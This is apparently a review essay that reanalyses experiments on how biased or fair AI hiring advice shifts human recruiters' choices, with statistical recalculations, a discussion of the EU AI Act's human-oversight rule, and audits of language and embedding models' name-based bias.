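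Wilson and Caliskan see this as a threat to autonomy because the advice overrode what participants would have chosen for themselves. If people follow the advice whichever group it favours, a fairer model should also lead to fairer choices, which Wilson calls the "bright side" of the study. However, advice severely biased towards non-white candidates produced equally lopsided choices, with the groups reversed. The experiment included neutral advice but no measurably biased recruiters, so it can't show whether neutral advice would bring a biased recruiter back to parity.

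In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) showed 782 participants photographs of young white men and women and asked them to choose character traits that fitted their first impressions. Earlier raters had scored each trait by how strongly people associate it with men or women. Participants were already biased when working alone, choosing more "male" traits for men and more "female" traits for women. They then judged new faces with recommendations from a simulated AI.

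Recommendations that followed the stereotype increased this bias, and those that went against the stereotype reversed it. This is much better evidence that advice can overcome a prejudice people already have, though forming a first impression is very different from hiring someone. A face doesn't reveal anyone's character, so here too people lost nothing by following the advice.

In the second of the four experiments, stereotyped advice left participants with a bias 46% as large as the advice's, while advice against the stereotype left them with an opposite bias only 29% as large as the advice's. Part of this difference arises because the measure starts from zero and ignores the bias participants already had. For example, if their original bias toward the stereotype was a seventh as large as the bias in the advice, and they gave both kinds of advice the same weight, 37.5%, the results would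 still be 46% and 29%.

Allan and colleagues also measured how often people accepted the recommended traits, and that measure doesn't have this problem. People accepted "male" and "female" traits equally often for women's faces, but they accepted "female" traits less often for men's faces, so at least some of the resistance was real.

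## The case that people keep their own bias whatever the advice

Researchers who think that people keep their own bias whatever the advice expect selective adherence, in which recruiters follow only the advice they like. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc introduced the term in 2023, according to Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach's *Michael is better than Mehmet* (2024). Participants in Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiment didn't follow algorithmic advice in every case, but they were more likely to follow a negative rating if it concerned someone from a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority.

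Selective adherence, which means following advice more often when it favors one group, can produce biased hiring even when the model is fair. Suppose a recruiter sees 100 pairs of one woman and one man, and the model recommends the woman in half of them. If the recruiter accepts every recommended man but overrides 20 of the 50 recommended women, 30 women and 70 men are hired, so the women's selection rate is 0.43 times the men's. The conformity rate, the share of decisions that match the advice, is 80%. Another recruiter with the same conformity rate might override ten women and ten men, and hire 50 of each. An audit of the model alone would not detect the first recruiter's bias.

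### Can accurate advice make discrimination worse?

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) illustrates an argument by the economist T. A. Khan that accurate, unbiased advice could make a recruiter who simply prefers to hire men discriminate more precisely.

In their example, a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6. The recruiter will hire her only if she seems at least two points better. With a perfect model, the recruiter sees that she is only one point better and hires the man. Without the model, the recruiter has to guess, and might put her at 8 and him at 5, in which case she gets the job because of that mistake.

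Accurate advice hurts women who are slightly better than their rivals but helps those who are much better. If the recruiter's guess at a woman's lead over her rival has a random error with a standard deviation of two points without the model, a woman who is one point better gets the job 31% of the time without the model and never with it. A woman who is three points better gets it 69% of the time without the model and always with it.

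### The Joint Research Centre experiment

Gaudeul and colleagues tested these ideas at the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service. They published the results in a 2024 conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and then in the longer 2025 report.

The researchers first recruited 528 adults in Italy and Germany to serve as real applicants. In February 2023, these adults spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, and got 61 sums right on average. They also played a trust game, in which they decided how much of 300 points to repay to a lender who had advanced them 100.

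That summer, 1,411 human resources (HR) and banking professionals from the two countries chose among these applicants. Each professional saw 12 pairs and picked one person from each pair to hire or lend to. The profiles gave gender, age, nationality, education, income and an "interview" score based on a questionnaire about motivation and confidence. Most pairs were a woman and a man from the same country, or an Italian and a German of the same gender.

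The choices affected everyone's pay. HR professionals earned four points for every correct sum by one of the people they hired, minus a wage of 100 points (€4.30), and bankers earned what one of their borrowers repaid. The applicants earned extra money only if somebody chose them.

The researchers randomly assigned the professionals to three groups. The first chose without advice. The second got advice from a "fair" model that used age, education, income and interview score, and the third from a "generic" model that also used gender and nationality. The generic models for hiring and lending both strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

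"Fair" here means only that the model wasn't given gender or nationality. Gaudeul and colleagues first tried to correct the training data for both biases at once, but couldn't get satisfactory results, so they left the two characteristics out, which made the model somewhat less accurate. A model like this can still put women at a disadvantage if, for example, they have lower incomes than men.

People who got advice saw an overall grade for each applicant and a separate grade for each characteristic, so someone with the generic model could see an applicant lose marks for being a woman. The instructions also told them which kind of model they had, warning users of the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate and assuring users of the fair model that relying on it would not.

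### What the professionals chose

| Arm | People | Choices between women and men | Choices between Italians and Germans |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 460 | Favoured women | German professionals favoured Germans; Italian professionals showed no clear bias |
| Fair model | 474 | No clear bias | German professionals still favoured Germans |
| Generic model | 477 | Shifted towards men | Shifted towards Germans |

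The regression for the group without advice holds the applicants' other characteristics constant. The coefficient for being a woman was +0.042 (p < .05), which means the group would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 54% of the time. The coefficient for being Italian was −0.028 and not statistically significant.

The effect of an applicant's nationality differed between German and Italian professionals. Professionals were less likely to choose an applicant from the other country (coefficient −0.035, p < .001). Combined with the average coefficient for nationality, this implies that German professionals would choose an Italian over an otherwise identical German about 44% of the time, and Italian professionals would do so about 51% of the time.

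Gaudeul and colleagues show the results with advice only in charts, and their descriptions of the generic model's effect on gender bias differ. According to the 2024 paper and the summary of the 2025 report, people who had favoured women without advice discriminated against them with the generic model. The detailed results in the 2025 report describe a smaller bias against men overall, and a bias against women only among male professionals. In both accounts, the model moved people towards its own bias.

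The evidence that the fair model removed the gender bias is weaker than it looks. The original bias of 0.042 was barely significant at the 5% level. If the estimate for the fair model is about as precise, even a fall to zero would not be statistically significant.

### What a 55% rate of following means

Even when a model graded one applicant two levels above the other, people chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. (In a conference abstract, Gaudeul and colleagues give 55% as the rate for advice in general.) With two applicants to choose from, someone who ignored the advice would still agree with it about half the time. So if people followed the advice on some pairs and ignored it on the rest, they followed it on only about one pair in ten.

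The true share may be even lower. The professionals preferred applicants with high incomes and good interview scores, and the models graded those applicants highly, so the professionals' choices would often have matched the grades anyway. The grades did have some influence of their own, since they still affected choices after the researchers controlled for the applicants' characteristics. But that influence was far smaller than in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, where the same calculation gave 67% to 81% for severely biased advice.

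Gaudeul and colleagues preregistered the prediction that people would follow the fair model more often than the generic one, but they found no difference. People also rated the two models as equally fair, even though they had been told in the instructions that one took gender and nationality into account. How much people said they relied on the advice didn't predict how often they followed it.

People rarely followed the model, which makes it harder to explain why the gender bias disappeared. If people follow a neutral model on a tenth of pairs, a coefficient of 0.042 should fall to about 0.038. The drop to nearly zero may be chance, or the fair model may have favoured men indirectly through another characteristic, such as income. The instructions may also have reduced the bias, since telling people that their model avoids discrimination may remind them to avoid it too. A group given the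 reminder but no model would have helped to separate these explanations.

### Did people follow the advice selectively?

People who rarely follow advice aren't necessarily selective about which advice they follow. Someone who follows one recommendation in ten at random will agree with the advice about as often as someone who follows only the recommendations they like. You can tell the two apart by comparing people with opposite preferences. In the invented example below, a fair model recommends the woman in half of all pairs.

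| How people use the advice | Person who leans towards women: women chosen | Person who leans towards men: women chosen | Difference | Choices that match the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 60% | 40% | 20 points | – |
| Follow a random tenth of it | 59% | 41% | 18 points | 55% |
| Follow a fifth of the recommendations they like and none of the others | 64% | 36% | 28 points | 54% |

The two people's choices become slightly more alike if they follow advice at random, but less alike if they follow it selectively. Khan's argument also implies that personal preferences should affect choices more when people get advice than when they don't.

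Gaudeul and colleagues asked the professionals about their preferences before the task began. Only 17% said that gender was irrelevant to them, and 10% said the same of nationality. People who said they preferred women or Italians were more likely to choose them, and this relationship was about equally strong whether they got advice from the fair model, the generic model or neither.

This result counts against Khan's argument and against selective adherence in the strict sense. The advice seems to have shifted everyone's choices by a similar small amount, leaving the differences between people unchanged. People kept their own preferences but also took on some of the generic model's bias, as the previous position predicts.

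The researchers' conclusion in the 2024 paper is closer to selective adherence. They write that people overrode the fair model to favour candidates they preferred, and followed the generic model more often when it shared their preferences. One result fits this conclusion, as the generic model, which favoured men, influenced male professionals more than female ones. The 2025 report is inconsistent on nationality, with the shift towards Germans described as larger among Italian professionals in one passage and larger among German professionals in the next.

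The measure of preferences also has problems. About 51% of the professionals said they preferred male applicants, yet those who worked without advice chose more women. In one regression for that group, stated preferences about gender didn't predict choices, although preferences about nationality, age, income and interview scores did. The survey also showed people a table of their stated preferences before they chose, which may have encouraged them to stick to them and pay less attention to the model.

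Interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest some reasons for ignoring advice. They thought they could judge individual cases better than an AI, especially "soft" qualities such as how someone comes across in an interview. They also complained that nobody told them whether their choices or the model's had turned out well, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. When their idea of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. A fair model may therefore have little effect in a firm whose managers prefer a certain kind of candidate.

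### Correcting a biased score

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach also looked for selective adherence, but they let people edit a model's scores. Their 260 participants were German speakers, and nearly 80% had no experience in human resources. Each took part in two hiring rounds, one for a manager and one for a software developer, which gave 520 scenarios.

In each round, participants saw eight male applicants, each with a photo, name, age, qualifications and a score that supposedly came from an algorithm. For half the participants, the scores reflected the applicants' qualifications. The others saw scores 10% lower for the two applicants with Turkish backgrounds than for equally qualified Germans. No group saw scores that favoured the Turkish applicants.

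People changed the biased scores slightly more than the fair ones. Across the whole sample, they raised the scores of Turkish applicants on average and lowered those of Germans. The researchers also showed them a final selection of two people, fixed in advance, which never included a Turkish applicant in the biased condition. Participants in that condition were more often dissatisfied with the selection. The average participant was working against the model's bias, whereas you would expect the opposite if most people held the same prejudice and used the scores to justify it.

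The only evidence for selective adherence is one correlation. The researchers tested whether three measures of attitudes towards Turkish people correlated with how much people edited the scores in each of the two rounds. Only one of the six correlations was significant. People with warmer feelings towards Turkish people changed the scores for the manager job more (p = .012). Those feelings explained about 2% of the variation in editing for that job, and a simple correction for six tests would raise the p-value to about .07.

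The test was also poorly suited to the question. Its p-value is consistent with a sample of all 260 participants, half of whom saw no biased advice. The measure counts changes in either direction, so someone who lowered a Turkish applicant's score further would count as relying less on the algorithm. I don't think this result supports selective adherence.

About 42% of participants given biased scores said they noticed a bias in favour of Germans, compared with 12% of those given fair scores. This suggests that the bias itself accounts for about 30 of the 42 percentage points. Those who noticed a bias were more often dissatisfied with the final selection, but they had not changed the scores significantly more than those who didn't. Wilson and colleagues are therefore only partly right to read the experiment as showing that people relied less on the advice once they noticed the bias.

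### Why so little copying?

People in Wilson and colleagues' experiment copied severely biased advice most of the time, while the professionals in the Joint Research Centre experiment barely followed the advice they received. One likely reason is that the professionals were choosing between unequal candidates. When one applicant has a better education and the other a better interview score, it is much easier to form and defend your own view than when the candidates are closely matched, as they were in Wilson and colleagues' experiment.

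Professionals could also see the reasons behind the advice, which a green tick or red cross does not give. Someone who thought education mattered more than income could see from the grades where the model's assessment differed from their own, and could discount its overall verdict.

Money is a less convincing explanation. It gave the professionals a reason to think carefully, but also a reason to follow the model. HR professionals with the generic model chose applicants who averaged 59.9 correct sums, while those the model recommended averaged 64.8, so following it would have earned them about €0.84 more. Without advice, the professionals did no better than chance, but they received no feedback that could have shown them this. The stakes may also have been too small to matter much to people with well-paid jobs.

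The warning about bias could explain why people were wary of the generic model, but not why they ignored the fair one just as often. Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach gave no warning, and their participants still corrected some of the scores. Those participants had a different clue, because they saw two men with nearly identical qualifications and different scores on the same page. In Wilson and colleagues' experiment, not every candidate could be chosen, so a red cross beside a good one didn't look like a mistake.

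These explanations are guesses, because the experiments differ in all these ways at once. Their participants also differ, and only the Joint Research Centre recruited professionals.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, interpret its output and override it, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. High-risk systems include those used in employment. The rules for these systems don't yet apply to hiring, because a 2026 amendment postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

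Article 14 warns overseers about relying too much on a model, but people can also cause discrimination by overriding one. A recruiter who can reject any recommendation can correct a biased model, but can also reject a fair model's recommendations out of bias. The amendment, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), acknowledges that harmful bias can also result from the actions of organisations that use a system, so it extends to them a limited permission to process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias. An employer could use this permission to check whether recruiters reject recommended candidates from one ethnic group more often than those from another, which an audit of the model alone would miss.

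## The case that the effect depends on which model gives the advice

Experiments so far have produced different results on how closely people follow advice, but they also differ in the task, the participants and the way the advice looked. To find out whether the model itself matters, researchers have to change only the model. The Joint Research Centre experiment compared two models, but participants were told which one they had. Peng and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2022 experiment. They showed the same slates to different people, some without advice and others with recommendations from one of three models, on a web page that looked the same for every model. They report that people became less biased with one model and more biased with another.

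The data are from August and September 2019, so the models are small text classifiers of that time, not the language models that Wilson and colleagues imitated. The experiment still matters because few others have compared people, models and teams on the same candidates, as Kaya and Bogers wrote in 2026.

### Where the biographies come from

The candidates were real people whose biographies appeared on the web. De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) developed the method for collecting them in *Bias in Bios*. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for lines that began with a name followed by "is a" and a job title, and found 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. People usually write such biographies in the third person, so the pronouns reveal gender. The first sentence gives the occupation, so the researchers removed it and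 trained models to guess the occupation from the rest.

The simplest of these is a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order and adds up a weight for every word that appears:

score for "surgeon" = starting value + sum of the weights of the words in the biography

In training, the model learns a high weight for words that are more common in surgeons' biographies than in other people's. It doesn't distinguish words about skill from words about gender, so if most surgeons in the training data are men, it treats "he" as evidence that someone is a surgeon. When De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names and swapped the gendered words in each biography, their bag-of-words model's predictions changed for 5.5% of people.

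Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data. The model correctly classified 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, a gender gap (women's rate minus men's) of −0.165. If a recruiter contacted only the surgeons the model had correctly classified, 11.6% of them would be women. In most occupations, the model did worse on whichever gender was in the minority. Across the 28 occupations, the correlation between the gender gap and women's share of the occupation was 0.85.

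Deleting names and pronouns reduced the gaps but did not close them, and the correlation only fell to 0.74. A bag-of-words model could still guess a person's gender correctly from the remaining text 65.5% of the time, and a neural network 68.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The neural network relied on words such as "husband" and "women".

### The slates and the models

Peng and colleagues rebuilt the dataset by the same method and got 397,907 biographies. They trained two models on 65% of them and drew the slates from a quarter that the models had not seen. One was a bag-of-words model, and the other was a single-layer neural network, which can respond to combinations of words but whose outputs are harder to explain. For each slate, a model recommended the four people it rated most likely to belong to the target occupation. A third "model" picked four at random.

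The researchers chose three pairs of occupations that their models often confused, and did so differently for men and women: attorneys and paralegals, surgeons and physicians, and professors and teachers. Each pair gave two tasks, such as finding the surgeons among physicians and finding the physicians among surgeons. Each slate had two women and two men from the target occupation, and two women and two men from the other. There were 200 slates for each of the six target occupations, or 1,200 slates and 9,600 biographies in all. One set of people judged every slate without advice, and three more sets each judged every slate with advice from one of the models, for a total of 38,400 judgements.

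The participants were US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and earned $15 an hour. Those who received advice saw either the target occupation or "Not Selected" next to each biography. The instructions described this as an AI's recommendation, which they were free to disregard. They saw no reasons for the recommendation and no measure of the model's confidence. Peng and colleagues tried to mask the candidates' names, but their sample page shows pronouns and one unmasked first name, so participants could usually tell which candidates were women.

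In this experiment, a candidate counts as "qualified" if their biography named the target occupation. Every slate therefore has a right answer, which was not true in the experiment by Avery and colleagues. But recognising a surgeon is a different task from judging who would make a good one, and a recruiter would seldom have to guess a candidate's occupation from a paragraph with the job title removed. The occupations were also ones in which the models had trouble with gender, so the results provide little evidence about jobs in which they had none.

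### Accuracy and the gender gap

The table shows the results for three of the six occupations. An asterisk marks a gender gap that Peng and colleagues found significant at the 1% level.

| Who chooses | Surgeons: true positive rate | Surgeons: gender gap | Paralegals: true positive rate | Paralegals: gender gap | Teachers: true positive rate | Teachers: gender gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0.61 | −0.06 | 0.60 | +0.09* | 0.53 | +0.10* |
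| Random model alone | 0.51 | −0.04 | 0.49 | +0.03 | 0.50 | −0.03 |
| Team with random model | 0.61 | −0.13* | 0.56 | +0.07 | 0.54 | +0.03 |
| Neural network alone | 0.89 | −0.07* | 0.87 | +0.11* | 0.86 | +0.03 |
| Team with neural network | 0.68 | −0.03 | 0.68 | +0.03 | 0.61 | +0.02 |
| Bag-of-words model alone | 0.82 | −0.16* | 0.78 | +0.23* | 0.87 | +0.04 |
| Team with bag-of-words model | 0.74 | −0.16* | 0.70 | +0.15* | 0.74 | +0.07 |

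Without help, people's true positive rate ranged from 0.52 for physicians to 0.61 for surgeons, compared with 0.5 for picking at random. Advice from either trained model raised it significantly in all six occupations, to between 0.61 and 0.70 with the neural network and between 0.66 and 0.75 with the bag-of-words model. Random advice did not significantly lower it.

People advised by either model would have chosen more accurately if they had copied its recommendations. In all six occupations, people chose more accurately with the bag-of-words model than with the neural network, even though the bag-of-words model was the more accurate of the two only for professors and teachers, and by no more than two percentage points. For surgeons, the neural network was right 89% of the time and the bag-of-words model 82%, but people were right 68% of the time with the neural network and 74% with the bag-of-words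 model.

People cite this experiment for its findings on gender gaps. Without a model, participants favoured women when choosing paralegals and teachers. With the neural network, they showed no significant gap in any occupation. With the bag-of-words model, they favoured women as paralegals and men as surgeons, although participants without a model showed no significant gap for surgeons. Peng and colleagues conclude that the neural network reduced human bias while the bag-of-words model seemed to create it. In the abstract in the 2022 conference proceedings, they state more generally that some models reduce the human-AI team's bias and others accentuate it.

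In the other three occupations, neither people alone nor any of the teams had a significant gap. The last four gender gaps for attorneys and for professors are identical (−0.04, −0.03, −0.06 and −0.03). This may be a coincidence or a copying error, but the main result doesn't depend on the figures for either occupation.

### Did the neural network remove the bias?

Peng and colleagues write that the neural network had no significant bias in any occupation, and they credit this "unbiased" model with correcting people's bias. But their own table shows three significant gaps for the neural network on its own: +0.11 for paralegals, +0.09 for physicians and −0.07 for surgeons. These are smaller than the bag-of-words model's worst gaps, but the gap for physicians is larger than that model's, which was +0.05 and not significant.

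The correction makes the result for paralegals much harder to explain. People and the neural network both favoured women, by 0.09 and 0.11, so a team that mixed their choices should have had a gap of about 0.10. The team's gap was 0.03. A neutral network would have explained the drop, because its advice would have diluted people's existing preference for women. People may have become suspicious when the network recommended three or four women and overridden it, but the paper does not test this. The drop could also be due to chance.

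The statistical tests can't rule out chance because they check whether each condition has a gap, not whether the conditions differ. Avery and colleagues' argument that a score removed bias has the same problem. Bland and Altman (2011), in *Comparisons against baseline within randomised groups are often used*, show that when two treatments are equally effective, this method can produce a false difference up to half the time. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a guide for authors and reviewers, calls the error very common.

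Peng and colleagues print no standard errors for the gaps, but the design allows a rough calculation. Each occupation had 200 slates with two qualified women and two qualified men, so every gap compares 400 women with 400 men. At a true positive rate of 0.6, and if the choices were independent:

standard error of one gap = √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400 + 0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.035

standard error of the difference between two gaps = √2 × 0.035 ≈ 0.05

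The choices were not quite independent, since people had to pick exactly four, but the calculation seems close. If you repeat it with each condition's true positive rate, it correctly predicts which of the 42 gaps in the paper's table are significant.

On these figures, a true gap of 0.09 would be significant at the 1% level only about half the time. So even if the neural network's advice left a gap of that size unchanged, there would be roughly a one-in-four chance of finding a significant gap for people alone but not for the team.

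In the direct comparisons below, a difference must be at least about 0.10 in either direction to be significant at the more lenient 5% level.

| Difference between two gender gaps | Surgeons | Paralegals | Teachers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network team minus person alone | +0.03 | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Random team minus person alone | −0.07 | −0.02 | −0.07 |
| Bag-of-words team minus person alone | −0.10 | +0.06 | −0.03 |
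| Bag-of-words team minus neural network team | −0.13 | +0.12 | +0.05 |

None of the changes in the first row is significant. For teachers, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.18, which is more than the original gap, to a rise of 0.02. The estimates suggest that the neural network reduced people's bias in these two occupations, but the experiment is too small to establish it.

Random advice is a useful check, because coin tosses can't correct anybody's beliefs about women. For teachers, it reduced the gap by 0.07, almost as much as the neural network did. For paralegals, it reduced the gap by only 0.02, but the gap was no longer significant. By the standard that Peng and colleagues apply to the neural network, random advice removed human bias in both occupations. They note the similarity and suggest that advice people can't make sense of may force them to reflect more on their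 choices. A simpler explanation is that people who sometimes follow a coin toss act on their own preferences less often.

Neither more reflection nor dilution explains the results for the surgeon slates. Both should have made the gap smaller, but the team with random advice had a significant gap of −0.13 in favour of men, compared with −0.06 for people alone and −0.04 for the random picks. People may have adhered selectively, accepting random recommendations of men more readily than those of women, but then you would expect a similar effect in the other direction for paralegals and teachers. If the −0.13 is mostly noise, noise can move a team's gap by seven or eight points, which is as much as the neural network appeared to move it anywhere.

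The case against the bag-of-words model is a little stronger. The surgeon gap was 0.10 further in men's favour with its advice than without, which is borderline significant. The comparison between the two teams matters most for this position, and the evidence there is better. Their gaps differed by 0.13 for surgeons and 0.12 for paralegals, both significant at the 5% level. Across all six occupations, the two teams differed more than chance would usually produce (p ≈ .02 on the same rough assumptions). So the choice of model probably affected how biased people's choices were, but it is much less certain that either model made people less biased than they would have been without one.

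Microsoft's *Hybrid Hiring* (2024) is a public release of all 38,400 judgements, so anyone can check these estimates. Because every condition used the same slates, a test that compares the conditions slate by slate could be more precise than the rough calculation here.

### Following a model when it is wrong

Peng and colleagues looked for an explanation in the conformity rate and found that people agreed with the bag-of-words model more often than with either of the others. A high conformity rate can mean that people and the model were both right, so the most informative cases are those in which the model was wrong.

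| Target occupation | Random model | Neural network | Bag-of-words model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attorney | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Paralegal | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| Physician | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Surgeon | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.81 |
| Professor | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Teacher | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.80 |

Across six occupations, people followed 70% to 81% of the bag-of-words model's mistakes, but only 50% to 66% of the neural network's. Peng and colleagues describe the difference between the two models as significant, though the tests they report compare each model with random advice. Their conclusion holds even without a direct test. People followed more of the bag-of-words model's mistakes in every occupation, by 8 to 20 percentage points, and each difference has a standard error of around 5 points. All six differences are very unlikely to have come out this way by chance.

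One possible reason is that the bag-of-words model makes the sort of mistakes people make anyway. Peng and colleagues measured how often people without advice made the same decisions as each model. The overlap was 0.53 to 0.61 for the bag-of-words model and 0.51 to 0.60 for the neural network, which was not a significant difference.

This check covers all decisions, most of which the models got right, so it could hide a difference in the mistakes. But the published figures are enough to work out how often people alone shared a model's mistakes. Each slate has as many places as qualified people, so the true positive rate is also the share of all eight decisions that are correct. It follows that:

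share of the model's mistakes that people make alone = 0.5 + (overlap − person's true positive rate) ÷ (2 × (1 − model's true positive rate))

For attorneys and the bag-of-words model, this gives 0.5 + (0.608 − 0.60) ÷ (2 × 0.22) ≈ 0.52. Rounding makes the results for single occupations rough, but the averages over the six occupations are almost the same for both models, at 0.46 for the bag-of-words model and 0.45 for the neural network. Peng and colleagues were therefore right that neither model resembled people more than the other did. When people saw the advice, they shared 76% of the bag-of-words model's mistakes and 62% of the neural network's. The advice must account for most of that difference.

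Two models of similar accuracy, presented in exactly the same way, had different amounts of influence on the people they advised. This is the firmest finding in the paper, and it does not depend on the doubtful comparisons between gender gaps. Wilson and colleagues could not have found this in their experiments, because they wrote all the advice themselves and attributed it to the same kind of tool.

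However, random advice misled people about as much as the neural network's advice did, although the neural network was right between 79% and 89% of the time. Without advice, people would have made about 43% of the random model's mistakes, and with its advice they made 62%. That increase of 19 points is slightly larger than the 17 points for the neural network. Participants who could judge the quality of the advice should have trusted the neural network more. It seems they could not, which is plausible because they did little better than chance without advice. But this makes the extra influence of the bag-of-words model even more puzzling.

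### Did people understand one model better?

Peng and colleagues suggest that people trusted the bag-of-words model more because they found it easier to understand. The model connects each word directly with an occupation, so a person might be able to guess why it recommended a candidate. A neural network's recommendations would be harder to understand, and random ones would be impossible to understand.

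Participants probably could not have reached this understanding. Somebody who knows how a bag-of-words model works could learn a lot by studying it, but participants did not know which kind of model they had and saw none of its weights. They received only eight labels on a single slate, and nobody told them afterwards whether the labels were right.

Two of the three papers that Peng and colleagues cite for the explanation give it little support. De-Arteaga and colleagues do remark that bag-of-words models are popular where people need to interpret the results, but they did not test this on anyone. They also say that they picked their own neural network because it was relatively simple and would be easy to interpret. (It was a different design from the one in the hiring experiment.)

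Peng and colleagues also cite a paper that did test people, but its results mostly point the other way. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some people saw the weight the model gave to each feature, and others saw only its predictions. Some models used two features and others eight. Everyone saw the same predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

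People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were better at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow it significantly more closely than others followed an eight-feature model whose workings they couldn't see. This counts against the explanation, which assumes that understanding a model leads people to trust it and that trust leads them to follow it.

One result does resemble the hiring experiment. The last two apartments in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model valued them far too highly. People who could see its workings corrected this mistake less than people who could not. But Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload, because the difference essentially disappeared when they added a note saying the apartments were unusual. Participants in the hiring experiment saw only a label beside each biography, whichever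 model advised them, so the bag-of-words model cannot have overloaded them with information.

A narrower version of the explanation might still work. A bag-of-words model tends to recommend people whose biographies contain words with large weights, and some of those words may be obvious to a reader. Someone who sees "surgeon" beside a biography and then spots the word "surgical" has a reason to accept the recommendation, even if they would not have chosen that person without it. The neural network may recommend people for combinations of words that nobody would notice. The experiment didn't record what participants looked at, so this is a guess. *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2022) later tested explanations more directly on a similar task.

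The difference could also come partly from who took part in each condition. Peng and colleagues prevented people from taking part in more than one condition, but they do not describe assigning them at random. If the people who worked with the bag-of-words model were in more of a hurry, they would have followed its advice more closely regardless of which model gave it. The researchers ran the experiment in two batches a few days apart with different participants, which makes a large chance difference between the groups less likely. The data are public, so anyone can check whether the difference appears in both batches.

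### Two models or two kinds of model?

The experiment tested one bag-of-words model and one neural network. It can show that these two had different effects, but not that neural networks in general lead to fairer choices. To show that, researchers would need to test several models of each kind, matched for accuracy and for their own gender gaps.

The lack of matching is a particular problem in the results for surgeons and paralegals, the only two occupations in which the bag-of-words team had a significant gap. The bag-of-words model alone had a gap of −0.16 for surgeons and +0.23 for paralegals, compared with −0.07 and +0.11 for the neural network, so it was more than twice as biased in both. People also followed it more. These two differences alone would have given the bag-of-words team a larger gap than the neural network team, even if the two kinds of model affected human judgement in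 the same way.

Much of the evidence for this position is therefore also evidence that people adopt a model's bias. This position adds that they do so to different degrees with different models, even when the models look identical to the user. This makes it harder to predict a team's bias from an audit of the model. An auditor could measure both models' gender gaps exactly and still not know that people would accept 81% of one model's mistakes about surgeons and 65% of the other's.

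Peng and colleagues believe that their less interpretable model reduced bias, but they do not recommend that employers choose a model because it is hard to understand. They call this a shortcut, and would prefer systems that ask people to reflect on and justify their decisions when there is a risk of bias. They also point out that their less biased team was the less accurate one. They mainly recommend testing a model together with the people who will use it before deploying it. The rough calculation above suggests that an employer would need more than 1,000 slates in each condition for a single occupation to detect a change of 0.06 in the gender gap, like the one for paralegals, with 80% power at the 5% level. That is over five times as many as in this experiment.

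## Which way the models themselves lean

A team's bias depends partly on the bias of the model it uses. As a benchmark for current models, employers in Kline and colleagues' audit favoured white names over Black ones by 2.1 percentage points.

### How to audit a model

Researchers audit models for bias the way they audit employers, using pairs of résumés that differ only in a cue to the candidate's identity. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) built 24,024 such pairs for entry-level American jobs, with a distinctively white name on one profile and a distinctively Black name on the other. They told 14 language models to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to give each candidate a phone interview.

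Only the pairs with different answers reveal a bias. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in 94% of pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the white candidate, and in 443 only the Black candidate:

gap = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white names

The same model can look more or less biased depending on the task. When it gives yes/no answers, a small preference changes the result only for candidates near its cut-off. Scores can show smaller preferences, and even a tenth of a point on a ten-point scale can matter a good deal in a choice between two similar candidates. If the difference between a woman's and a man's scores has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, a bonus of 0.1 for women means that the woman is chosen about 57% of the time.

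Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, had 22 models choose between two CVs from the same profession, one with a man's name and one with a woman's, and then choose again with the names swapped. Across 70 professions, the models picked the woman 56.9% of the time. When the same models scored the CVs one at a time, women's advantage was negligible. Most models also tended to pick whichever candidate was listed first.

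People who choose from a slate of candidates should pay more attention to the comparison. A tool that selects the four highest-scoring candidates out of eight is comparing them, even if it scored each one separately.

### The 2024 audit of embedding models

The best-known evidence that AI favours white candidates comes from embedding models, an older kind of system. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A recruitment tool can then shortlist the résumés whose numbers are closest to those of the job description. Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models this way in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, using 554 résumés, 571 job descriptions and 120 names.

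The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of tests and women's names in only 11.1%. Black men fared worst, and in some comparisons every test favoured the other group. These are percentages of statistical tests, not candidates, so they don't show how strong the preference was. They are consistent with 23 and 3 out of 27 tests, which would be one test for each model in each of the nine occupations.

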